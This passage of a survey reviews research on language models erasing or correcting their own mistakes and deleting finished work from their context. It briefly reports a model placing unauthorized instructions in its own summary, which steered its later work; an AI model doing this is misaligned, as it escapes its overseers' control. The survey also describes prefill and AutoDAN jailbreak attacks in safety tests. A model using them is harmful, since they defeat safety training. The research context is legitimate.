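| Helpfulness score on MT-Bench | 6.68 | 7.12 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, but its results table shows 5.2%. Helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. Both models used the reset token very rarely, if at all, on ordinary requests.

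In the third row of the table, an attacker edits the model's own turn by inserting an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", and lets the model continue. Without a reset token, Llama continued with a harmful answer 85% of the time. With the token, it reset in 98.9% of cases. A model can therefore learn to reject text in its own turn, at least when it has seen that kind of text in training.

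The unsafe answers used in training were off-policy text, taken from an existing collection of conversations with other models. Training on them still worked, probably because unsafe text is easy to recognize whoever wrote it. Zhang and colleagues expect invented facts and reasoning errors to be harder to correct, because the model must first notice them. Even for safety, the training did not fully stop AutoDAN, an attack that produces long prompts unlike any in the training data and still succeeded against Llama 37% of the time.

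Resets also waste tokens, and some of them discarded a safe opening. On the safety prompts, users of the Llama model waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and the lost throughput, with little loss of safety.

### Writing with a cursor

A backspace can delete only from the end of the text. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained small models (100 and 300 million parameters) to write with a cursor that can move anywhere in their output. At each step the model inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the cursor's left, or stops. Separate software carries out these actions to produce the text. The model reads only the list of actions, so a deleted word stays in its context, followed by the action that deleted it. As with the reset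 token, the deletion changes only the text that readers see.

To teach deletion, Diab inserted a wrong token, followed immediately by a deletion, before about 5% of the correct tokens in the training sequences. Each wrong token came from within four positions of the correct one in the same text. As in the reset training, the loss covered the deletion and the correction but not the wrong token.

The trained models used the delete action about three times per hundred new tokens. All but 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the token generated just before. The original GPT-2 assigned the deleted tokens a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens the models kept. The replacement was more likely than the deleted token in 68 to 71% of cases.

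Diab calls the behavior behind these figures a local clean-up and doesn't take it as evidence of better text. If a token has a probability of 0.002, almost any new draw will be likelier, whether or not it improves the passage. The finished texts were no less repetitive than those of models trained without deletion, and three automated judges rated the two sets of texts about equally. Two of the judges clearly preferred an ordinary model of the same size to every version of Reviser.

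Diab then inserted single mistakes and measured the probability that the model's next action would be to delete them. The probability was 0.85 to 0.87 for a repeat of the previous token, 0.51 to 0.53 for a token from nearby in the text (the kind of mistake used in training), and 0.14 to 0.19 for a random token. For a plausible word sampled from GPT-2, it was 0.05, about the same as for a correct token. Many of the sampled words were acceptable choices, but even when GPT-2 gave the word a very low probability, the model deleted it less than 10% of the time.

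Further tests on the 100-million-parameter model varied the source of the wrong tokens in training. The table shows the probability of deletion after each kind of planted token.

| Source of the wrong tokens in training | Random token | Repeated token | Correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby positions in the same text | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Random draws, weighted by how common each token is | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
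| GPT-2's guesses from the preceding text | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each model learned mainly to delete the kind of mistake it had practised on. GPT-2's guesses most closely resemble a language model's real mistakes, but training on them taught the model little about deleting the other two kinds. A model of this size may be unable to tell a plausible wrong word from a right one immediately after writing it. The evidence that a word is wrong often comes later in the text. Diab also tried training the model to return and fix a mistake after one or three more tokens, or at the end, but these versions wrote worse text.

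Reviser did better at correcting a finished draft written by someone else. On a set of editing tasks, a version trained for editing needed a third as many steps as a model of the same size that rewrote the whole text. It also scored higher overall, though it was worse at correcting grammar. Editing tasks often include an instruction specifying what to change, whereas the model has to find the mistakes in its own writing without help.

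### Leaving the error in and correcting it

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, asked why a model that can correct a mistake afterwards doesn't do so immediately. They suggest that it has seen few examples of a mistake followed by its correction, because writers delete the errors they notice before publishing.

The researchers tested this with models trained from scratch on artificial school math problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of bags in several rooms, and the solution computes them one at a time. A typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts into the training solutions and followed each one with a special token meaning "go back" and then a correct step. The false start stays in the text, so the model can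 read it for the rest of the solution.

The hardest problems in one test needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. Models trained on error-free solutions solved 78% of these hardest problems. When the training solutions had a 50% chance of a false start at each step, accuracy rose to 94 or 95%, depending on whether the question came before or after the description. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on false starts saw fewer problems.

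Training on so many mistakes did not lead the models to make more of them, because the mistakes varied. If a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples start wrongly, each correct option has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most probable option will therefore start correctly. With a 20% chance of a false start in training, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. For the same reason, it made little difference whether the loss covered the false starts. In Reviser, leaving the wrong tokens out of the loss seemed to improve the text, but the difference was not much larger than the variation between two identical runs.

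Adding the skill later was much harder. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on the same false starts with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters, but this brought no significant improvement. Training all the parameters worked but required as much data as the original training. Detecting a mistake was far easier. A small addition to the model trained on error-free solutions was enough to read from its internal vectors whether a quantity was ready to compute.

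The inserted false starts were the same kind of mistake the models make, but most of them were probably easier to recognize. The software chose them at random from all the quantities that weren't ready to be computed, whereas Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many of the models' own mistakes are systematic and arise when the model's internal state wrongly marks a quantity as ready. Ye and colleagues also found that the false starts needn't be real errors. Presenting a later step of the solution as a false start worked nearly as well, even though some of those steps could correctly have come first.

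Errors in this setting also do unusually little harm, because a false start only names a quantity and contains no wrong number that a later step could use. In the addition example, later steps could still use the wrong subtotal of 70, even after a correction. Ye and colleagues present their work as a guide to what future training data might need, and don't claim that their artificial problems would themselves improve a large model.

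### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Before such training was common, researchers tried asking models to check their work. Early papers reported large gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that information, a condition called intrinsic self-correction, revision made results worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

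Ye and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o could still respond that a faulty solution was correct, even when they told it which line contained the mistake.

Fine-tuning a model to produce a right answer after a wrong one often fails to teach it to correct its own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The wrong answers used for training come from the model as it was before fine-tuning, or from another model. Training changes the model's own first attempts, so it ends up learning to correct mistakes it no longer makes. In their tests, the fine-tuned model kept getting better at correcting the stored first attempts while getting worse at correcting new ones of its own. Fine-tuned models also tended to settle on the simpler strategy of giving the best possible first answer and then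 hardly changing it.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts that the model generates during training, so it learns to correct the mistakes it currently makes. In the first stage, the model is rewarded for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. The penalty prevents training from improving only the first answer. In the second stage, the reward covers both attempts, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

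On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second before SCoRe training. After training, it scored 60.0% and 64.4%. The change between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, which the paper reports as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones.

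Two differences could explain why random false starts worked and fine-tuning on stored mistakes did not. Ye and colleagues trained on the false starts from the beginning, and their problems allow only a limited range of mistakes, which random choices can cover. Mistakes in ordinary mathematics are too varied for that, so it matters more which ones the training includes.

### Adding "Wait" and what reasoning models changed

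A single edit to a model's output can also prompt it to correct an error. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's models. When the fine-tuned model tries to end its reasoning trace, the software replaces the end token with the word "Wait". The model then continues, often rechecking what it has written. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry", but it recounted after "Wait" and found three.

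This edit removes the last token and inserts text into the assistant's turn, so it causes no state mismatch. The text mismatch is probably small too, since reasoning traces often contain the inserted word at such points. The mistakes are the model's own because the edit comes after its real attempt.

The method raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. The test has only 30 problems, so the model solved just two more. The software also adds the word whether or not the answer is right, so the model may abandon a correct one. Repeating the edit brought diminishing gains, and repeating it too often could send the model into a loop.

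Reinforcement learning has since made this kind of prompting less necessary. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by rewarding correct final answers and the right output format, without showing it examples of corrections. Its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its traces grew longer as it began to re-examine earlier steps. Every mistake it learned to correct was one it had just made. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from correction, because the model may also have made fewer mistakes in the first place.

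The 2023 result therefore describes models without this training and shouldn't count as a general limit on language models. Reasoning models also have little or no self-correction blind spot. But their training mostly covers errors that arise in ordinary reasoning traces, which may be why they often follow bad passages like those Yang and colleagues planted.

### What erasing hides

Erasing an error saves space in the context only if the erased text is removed from it, as in SequenceMatch. Reviser's context grows with each deletion, because it holds the wrong token, the delete action and the replacement. A reset likewise keeps the rejected answer in the context until the new one is finished. Writing past errors can add very few tokens if errors are rare, as in the mathematics models that went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. In a reasoning trace, though, a wrong approach and its correction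 may take up thousands of tokens.

The greater disadvantage of complete erasure is that the model can't take account of the failed attempt when it tries again. Ye and colleagues also tested erasure on a model trained on error-free solutions, using the detector to check each sentence. When it found a mistake, the software deleted the sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per problem. On the problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for the model trained on false starts.

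The comparison isn't entirely fair to erasure, because the second model was also trained differently. Erasure also depended on a detector that was right 99% of the time overall but caught only about 60% of the model's real mistakes. A perfect detector gave much better results. Still, the small gain is consistent with systematic mistakes, which a model tends to repeat when it starts again from the same text.

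Keeping the error carries the opposite risk, the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. But they planted errors without adding corrections after them. A reset or go-back token marks the preceding text as rejected. After a reset, the models' answers were almost always safe, even though the unsafe opening was still in the context. The marks that Yuan and colleagues added to unreliable words had a similar but weaker effect.

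With a reset token or a cursor, the model can use the failed attempt while the reader sees only the clean version. This works well for someone who wants a finished letter, but less well for someone who has to judge how far to trust an answer, because three abandoned attempts at a calculation are a reason to check the fourth. The operator could preserve that evidence outside the text by keeping a record of deletions and resets.

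## Discarding finished work in long tasks

An agent that repairs software may read a test log of 20,000 tokens to find one failing line, and a reasoning model may write several pages to work out a single number. Once the model has the line or the number, it may never need the rest. But the text stays in the context, where it takes up cache memory and can distract the model. Several methods therefore delete finished work, some within one reasoning trace and some across an agent's session.

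Deleting finished work can change a model's score for three reasons. The score may fall because the model lost information it still needed, or because the shortened text is in a format that was rare in its training data, which is a form of text mismatch. The score may also rise because distracting text is gone. These effects can cancel out, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model lost nothing important.

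### Deleting the working and keeping the answer

*PENCIL* (2025) adds three special tokens to a model's vocabulary, which work roughly like the words "call", "separate" and "return". After each new token, software checks whether the text matches the left side of the following rule. If it does, the software replaces it with the right side:

C ⊕ call ⊕ T ⊕ separate ⊕ A ⊕ return → C ⊕ A

C is everything before the call, T is the model's working, and A is the answer. Suppose a model trained this way has to add 17, 25, 38 and 46:

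| Stage | What the model writes | What the context holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call. 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1. 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Separate. 17 + 25 = 42. Return. | The request; 17 + 25 = 42 |
| 2 | Call. 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1. 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Separate. 38 + 46 = 84. Return. | The request; 17 + 25 = 42; 38 + 46 = 84 |
| 3 | Call. 2 + 4 = 6. 4 + 8 = 12. Separate. 42 + 84 = 126. Return. | The request and all three results |

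Calls can also contain other calls. If the model had opened an outer call before stage 1, the two subtotals would be part of that call's working, and closing it would leave only the 126. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) compares this to a call stack, the list in which a computer keeps track of unfinished subroutines. The context only has to hold the results so far and the working that is still open. However, the model can't recheck working it has deleted. If it had written 74 in stage 2, the context would no longer contain the step where the mistake arose.

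*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how PENCIL let models with only 25 million parameters solve hard logic puzzles within a context of about 2,000 tokens. Those models learned the puzzles from scratch in PENCIL's shortened format, but a large model that already writes long, continuous traces has to learn the format first.

### Replacing blocks of reasoning with summaries

Kontonis and colleagues taught this to existing reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary traces don't mark where one step ends and the next begins, so the researchers prepared 228,000 traces written by another model, QwQ-32B:

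1. A program splits each trace into sentences and keeps code and long formulas whole.
2. A language model scores every gap between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction).
3. An algorithm chooses where to cut, with at least 200 tokens in each block.
4. A language model compresses each block into a short summary, which the researchers call a memento. It should keep the formulas, values and decisions that later steps need.
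5. A second call to the language model grades the summary out of 10. If the grade is below 8, the first call rewrites the summary using a list of what was missing.

The algorithm in step 3 looks for the cuts that maximize

(1/K) Σ s_b − 0.5 · σ/μ

where K is the number of blocks, s_b is the score of each chosen gap, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. Without the second term, the algorithm would tend to produce one very long block and several tiny ones.

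The grading in step 5 raised the share of summaries that reached a grade of 8 from 28% on the first attempt to 92% after two rounds. In one example about a series of basketball games, the first summary mentioned the general approach but left out the formula that the next block needed. The finished summaries average 194 tokens, for blocks of about 1,150 tokens.

Training then has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write blocks and mementos while it can still attend to all earlier tokens. In the second, a mask stops the tokens after each memento from attending to the block it summarizes, though the memento itself still can. During inference, the serving software removes a block's entries from the KV cache as soon as its memento is complete, but keeps the memento's entries.

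The table shows average accuracy on eleven mathematics competitions and the largest size the cache reached. The "ordinary fine-tuning" columns give results for a control model trained on the same traces without blocks or mementos.

| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary fine-tuning | With mementos | Largest cache, ordinary fine-tuning | Largest cache, with mementos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 2.82 GB | 1.08 GB |
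| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 55.1% | 51.4% | 48.7% | 3.48 GB | 1.25 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 4.51 GB | 1.74 GB |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52.7% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 3.78 GB | 3.43 GB |

In all four models, most of the loss came from fine-tuning on another model's traces. Qwen3-8B lost 9.2 points, but comparison with the control shows that deletion accounts for at most 4.1 of them. Deletion saved little memory in Olmo because 24 of its 32 layers already attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens.

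The deletions rarely make a problem unsolvable for a model. Given 64 attempts at each problem from three years of the AIME competition, the models with mementos solved almost the same problems as the unmodified ones, but less consistently. Reinforcement learning with the deletions switched on then raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45.1% to 49.4%. That matches the control, which had no reinforcement learning, but is still below the unmodified model. Mementos can also lead a model to write more. On one problem, Qwen3-8B needed about 31,000 tokens with mementos and 10,000 without.

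### Useful information in stale states

The model computes each memento's cached states while the full block is still visible, so they continue to reflect the block after it is removed. Kontonis and colleagues tested whether these states still helped. Qwen3-8B wrote every memento in the normal way, but in one condition the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the mementos alone. The text of the mementos stayed the same, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

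Stale states were a risk in the cache repairs described earlier, where recomputation was the safe choice, but here they held useful results from the deleted working. The 15-point drop may overstate how much they held, because the second stage of training included only mementos whose states were computed while the block was visible, not recomputed ones. A model trained to continue from recomputed summaries might lose less.

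A second experiment gives more direct evidence that information survives deletion. The researchers inserted a random five-digit number into a block and trained a small network to read the digits from the cached states of nearby mementos. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. The network got 60 to 70% right from the same block's memento, even though the memento's text had nothing to do with the number. It still got 26.7% right for Qwen3-8B and 23.0% for Qwen3-32B from the next memento, which the model computed after the block was deleted. It did no better than chance from the memento before the block. The network may find information that the model never uses.

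In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with simpler preparation. They cut traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarized each piece in a sentence or two. Training on this format without deleting anything raised Llama-Nemotron-8B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6. A version trained with meaningless filler in place of the summaries scored 72.2, so part of the gain did not come from the summaries' content.

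Deleting each piece after its summary removed about 85% of the reasoning from the context and lowered the average to 67.2, below the model trained on ordinary traces. The loss was largest on the 2024 AIME, where the score fell from 63.3% (19 problems) to 46.7% (14 problems). Sarwar and colleagues offer two explanations. Cutting at "Wait" can split a step in half, and a summary sometimes misses the conclusion of its piece. Neither problem does much harm while the full working remains in the context, but after the deletion the model has only the summaries of its earlier work to rely on.

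### Deleting passages without a summary

Some reasoning doesn't need a summary because it led nowhere or repeats an earlier step. *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a separate module for finding such passages. The module is meant to prevent a common failure in long traces, where the model gets stuck in a loop. When Qwen3-8B worked on competition problems, 31 of its 480 traces reached the context limit, and 26 of those were looping by then.

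The module is a LoRA adapter that the software switches on after every 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The model then lists the passages to delete by giving the first and last words of each. A program removes them, the software switches the adapter off, and the model continues from the shortened text. In the main experiments, the software recomputed the cached states after each deletion. In small pilot tests, keeping the old states and correcting only their positions worked almost as well. That differs from the result with mementos, probably because the later states hold little that the model needs from a redundant passage.

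To train the module, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose about 8,000 deletions in existing traces. They then let a model finish each problem eight times from the original text and eight times from the shortened text, and kept the 6,648 proposals that didn't reduce accuracy. The table gives average scores on six sets of hard problems.

| Model | No deletion | The model itself, prompted to delete | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to delete | Trained module |
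|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.5% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.2% | 67.5% | 70.1% | 70.5% |

Zheng and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes deleted useful clues, which the reasoning model then had to work out again. Two methods that delete tokens with low attention scores averaged 42.1% and 37.7% on Qwen3-8B, worse than no deletion, and often caused the model to loop.

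On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score rose from 16.1% to 18.0% with deletion. The gain was much larger on questions where the model's traces ran past 80,000 tokens, with accuracy of 0% without deletion and about 50% with it. This larger gain probably exaggerates the benefit. If the researchers chose these questions by the length of the standard model's traces, they selected cases where its single attempt had gone badly, and a second attempt without deletion might have solved some of them too.

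### Clearing tool results and compacting the history

In an agent's session, much of the text comes from tools rather than the model. Software can delete old tool results, or compact the history by replacing both the results and the model's own messages with a summary. According to Anthropic, there is reason to do this even when the context has room left, because models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect known as context rot.

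Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends clearing tool results for agents that use tools heavily. The service removes the old results before the model reads the request. According to Agno, which makes software for building agents, the tool calls stay in the context unless the developer chooses otherwise, so the model can still see which file it opened and reopen it if needed.

*Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, compacts its history. The model summarizes the conversation, keeping design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and leaving out redundant tool results. It then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Developers who write their own compaction instructions should first make sure that the summary includes everything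 relevant, and only then remove what is unnecessary.

Shao and colleagues explain that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also summarizes its history when the context reaches a set length. They list several systems whose developers trained a model to work with this kind of compaction, including Composer, the model behind the coding program Cursor. Devoto and colleagues describe a newer, experimental mode in Codex that lets the model keep notes and open a fresh context when it chooses. They suspect that OpenAI trains its models for such tools, but they have no direct evidence.

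A summary can also carry over things that it shouldn't. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested agents by deleting information from the original text after the agent's own summary had restated it in other words. In 80% of episodes in one test, the agent still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn, although it never wrote the deleted words. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which a model put unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and these instructions affected its later work.

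Deleting old text doesn't always save money either. Many providers charge less for input that they can take from the cache, but full price for everything after an edit. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, assumed that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, deleting d tokens that have s tokens after them costs an extra 0.9s once and saves 0.1d on every request. The deletion pays for itself after

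0.9s / 0.1d = 9s/d requests.

If an agent deletes a 20,000-token log with 10,000 tokens after it, it starts saving money at the fifth request. If it deletes a 1,000-token result with 3,000 tokens after it, it needs 27 requests to break even, and another edit in the meantime adds a new charge. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested 21 ways of deleting text once it was two turns old, each on two coding agents. If all input tokens had the same price, 26 of the 42 combinations would have been cheaper than keeping everything, but none were cheaper with the discount for cached tokens.

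### Letting the model choose what to delete

Devoto and colleagues compared automatic compaction with compaction that the model controls. In the automatic version, the software summarized the history when the context was 80% full, and kept the original instructions and the ten latest events. In the other version, the model could replace any range of events with a summary of its own and retrieve the originals later. It could see how full the context was and was instructed to consider compacting at 85%.

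OfficeQA Pro v2 is a set of 90 questions about US government finances that requires searching a large collection of documents. With a context of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with automatic compaction and 56% with its own compaction, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The advantage shrank with larger contexts, and it was much smaller on a set of machine learning competitions that needed less context.

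GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted their context in 42 to 53% of tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. When warned that its context was nearly full, Opus usually gave its answer and stopped. With small contexts, it scored lower than it did with automatic compaction. GPT-6.1 Sol made the largest cuts, typically shrinking the context by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the others. It retrieved deleted material after 19% of its compactions, so being able to undo deletions may have made large cuts less risky.

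Some models compacted too early without the instruction about timing. With a 128,000-token context window, Kimi typically first compacted when the window was 29% full, compared with 84% when it had the instruction. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction.

Shao and colleagues go further and give the model its whole context as a file that it can edit with ordinary shell commands. They call the result a context language model, although it needs no special training. Models edited their contexts in ways the researchers hadn't specified. One kept a scoreboard of its helper agents and updated it 163 times, which held its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. Another wrote a small function to shorten old search results and used it 37 times.

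When Qwen3.6-27B edited its own context, with room for 32,000 tokens, it answered 59.4% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of document research. That was 11.4% more than with Codex-style summaries, and it took 21.5% less computation. On ten software tasks that each ran for up to 12 hours, the model scored 44.6 with self-editing and 42.3 with automatic summaries, and self-editing used less than half as much computation.

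*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) tests a more limited version in which the model can delete tool results, but not the user's instructions or its own messages. The model replaces each deleted result with a short note, and the software archives the original. In the main test, GLM-5.3-Flash had to find and repair a fault in an online shop's checkout while several other parts of the system were also failing, and then do an unrelated programming task.

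| | Everything kept | Model deletes tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the last request | 912,492 | 231,951 |
| Total input tokens | 45.8 million | 23.0 million |
| Number of requests | 121 | 185 |
| Time | 1,730 seconds | 2,025 seconds |
| Estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28 to $1.44 |

Both runs passed the two checks on the repair, and neither fully completed the second task. With only one run of each kind, the figures show that large savings are possible but not how common they are. There were no savings in a second pair of runs, on building an application, and in an earlier test the work was worse after deletion. The saving in the first pair is compatible with the less favorable results for coding agents, because the model deleted results in only nine batches and the provider charged a quarter of the normal price for cached tokens rather than a tenth, so a deletion broke even after 3s/d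 requests.

### Telling the three causes apart

Lost information is the easiest cause to isolate. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested each of 21 kinds of deletion twice, once after a two-turn delay and once immediately. Both versions leave the same kind of gaps in the older history, but with immediate deletion the agent never reads the deleted tool results. The number of solved tasks fell significantly in 19 of 42 comparisons with immediate deletion and in only 5 of 42 with the delay. The agent therefore needs much of what a tool returns only briefly.

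The agents' behavior supports the same conclusion. After tool results were removed, the share of file reads that repeated an earlier one rose to as much as 7.5 times the normal level with the delay, and 10.6 times without it. An agent that has to reread a file was missing information it needed, even if it eventually solves the task. Deleting the agent's own reasoning usually did no measurable harm, which is consistent with the small loss that MiniMax reported for M2 on the same benchmark.

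Shao and colleagues built four artificial tasks to test for lost information. In one, the model has to keep certain facts word for word while it processes up to 24 times as much text as its context can hold. In another, it keeps a Sudoku board up to date as a user sends moves. GPT-5.4 lost or invented details in both when it relied on summaries. Poor reasoning can't explain these errors, because the tasks need almost no reasoning or outside knowledge.

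The effect of an unfamiliar format seems to be smaller, at least in capable models. In 18 of the 42 delayed comparisons, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted randomly chosen tokens, which leaves broken text unlike anything in an ordinary session. At least 13 of those 18 showed no significant loss, though each run had only 100 tasks, so a loss of a few tasks could go unnoticed. The Free()LM results also support this conclusion, because the reasoning model improved without any training on shortened text.

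Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. Training raised its score from 28.8% to 42.5% when it edited its own context, and from 34.7% to 42.1% with automatic summaries. The gain was about 6 points larger with self-editing, which suggests that the model had to learn how to edit its context. It may have become better at reading edited text or at choosing what to delete, and these results don't separate the two.

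Relief from distracting text is the hardest to demonstrate, because deletion also makes room for more work. The best evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues' largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It scored slightly higher with deletion and a 64,000-token limit than without deletion and a 128,000-token limit, so extra room can't be the reason. But extra room may explain some of GPT-6.1 Sol's 35-point gain on OfficeQA Pro v2, because deletion may have prevented requests from exceeding the limit. Whenever a request did, the software dropped the oldest events and tried again, and after three failures it counted the answer as wrong.

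A cleaner test would replace the finished work with neutral text of the same length, as one study did when it replaced a chatbot's old replies with repeated acknowledgements. If the score rose as much as it does after deletion, the problem would be the content of the old text; otherwise, it would be the length. None of these studies of reasoning traces and agents included that comparison.

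## Models that can revise any part of their text

The models described so far write from left to right, so they need special training or software to handle a change in the middle of their text. A masked diffusion model works on all parts of its text at once. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. It is trained on texts with gaps, so a text with a missing word in the middle resembles its training data. But the standard version can't change a word once it has filled it in, and the versions that can change words reintroduce both mismatches in new forms.

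### Filling in the blanks

Training replaces randomly chosen tokens in a finished text with a special token that stands for a blank, and the model predicts the original tokens. The share of blanks varies from text to text, so the model trains on nearly empty texts as well as nearly complete ones. Its attention runs in both directions, so it can use the words after a blank as well as those before it.

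To write an answer, the model starts with the request followed by blanks. In each pass, it assigns probabilities to the possible words for every blank, and the software fills in some of the blanks, usually those where the model is most confident. In the next pass, the model reads the text with these words in place. Filling several blanks per pass saves time, but Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, points out that the choice of one word can't depend on the others chosen in the same pass.

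Suppose a model has learned two equally common sentences, "Cows give us milk" and "Hens give us eggs". If "give us" is already in place, the model assigns "Cows" and "Hens" a probability of 0.5 each for the first blank, and "milk" and "eggs" 0.5 each for the last. If the software draws both words in one pass, half of the results will be "Hens give us milk" or "Cows give us eggs". Two passes prevent this because the first word is already filled in when the model predicts the last.

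A standard masked diffusion model can't revise a token it has already written. Its training corrupts text only by replacing tokens with blanks, so the model learns only to fill in blanks. *Edit Flows* (Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as equivalent to a model that writes each token once, in any order. *Beyond Masks* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that errors can therefore build up much as they do in left-to-right models.

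### Blanking doubtful words again

One remedy is to turn a doubtful word back into a blank and predict it again. Many systems leave the choice of words to a rule in the software, such as blanking those with low probabilities. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*, instead trained models to make the choice themselves, by allowing "blank" as a prediction at every position. In each pass of Reflective Masking, the software does one of three things at each position:

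- If the position holds a word and the model gives "blank" a higher probability than that word, it blanks the word.
- If the position holds a word and the model doesn't, it keeps the word.
- If the position is blank, it fills in the most likely word.

For training, the researchers damage a correct text x* by blanking some words and replacing others with wrong ones. Let zᵢ be what now stands at position i. The model's target there is:

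τ(zᵢ, xᵢ*) = "blank" if zᵢ is a wrong word, and xᵢ* if zᵢ is a blank or already correct

Training minimizes the negative log-probability of these targets:

Loss(θ) = E[ − Σᵢ log p(τ(zᵢ, xᵢ*) | a)ᵢ ]

The sum runs over the positions the model may change, and E is the average over training texts and random damage. The input a combines the damaged text with a record of what each position held earlier, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The table shows an example with invented probabilities, where the correct text is "Cows give us milk".

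| Damaged text | Target | Probability of the target | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | blank | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| give | give | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| (blank) | us | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| milk | milk | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is 0.89, and more than half of it comes from the wrong word. If this model were generating text, it would blank "Hens" and fill in "us" in the same pass, leaving "(blank) give us milk". It could fill in "Cows" in the next pass. The four words alone don't show whether "Hens" or "milk" is the mistake. In training, the correct text determines which word is wrong, but when generating, the model has to rely on the request or the surrounding sentences.

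Blanking a word can lead the model to repeat the same mistake, as complete erasure can in a left-to-right model. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues keep a record of each position's earlier contents. They rotate each earlier token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's age, then add the results to the current token's vector.

They tested the record on a tiny model that corrected Sudoku boards with 4 to 20 wrong digits. The model restored 82.4% of boards exactly without the record and 93.4% with it. The share of blanked errors that the model refilled with the same wrong digit fell from 0.57% to 0.03%. A typical board has about 12 wrong digits, so 0.57% is roughly seven repeats per 100 boards, and avoiding them could explain much of the gain.

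In one of their examples, a correction spreads through the text. The model had to rewrite −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and find a + b. It first wrote "−2 + 4 = 2" and gave 2 as the answer. Later it blanked the −2 and the 4, replaced them with −1 and 5, changed the sum to 4, and finally changed the answer to 4. For a while the text contradicted itself, as happens when someone rewrites a line in place, but here the model could also revise the parts that depended on the old line.

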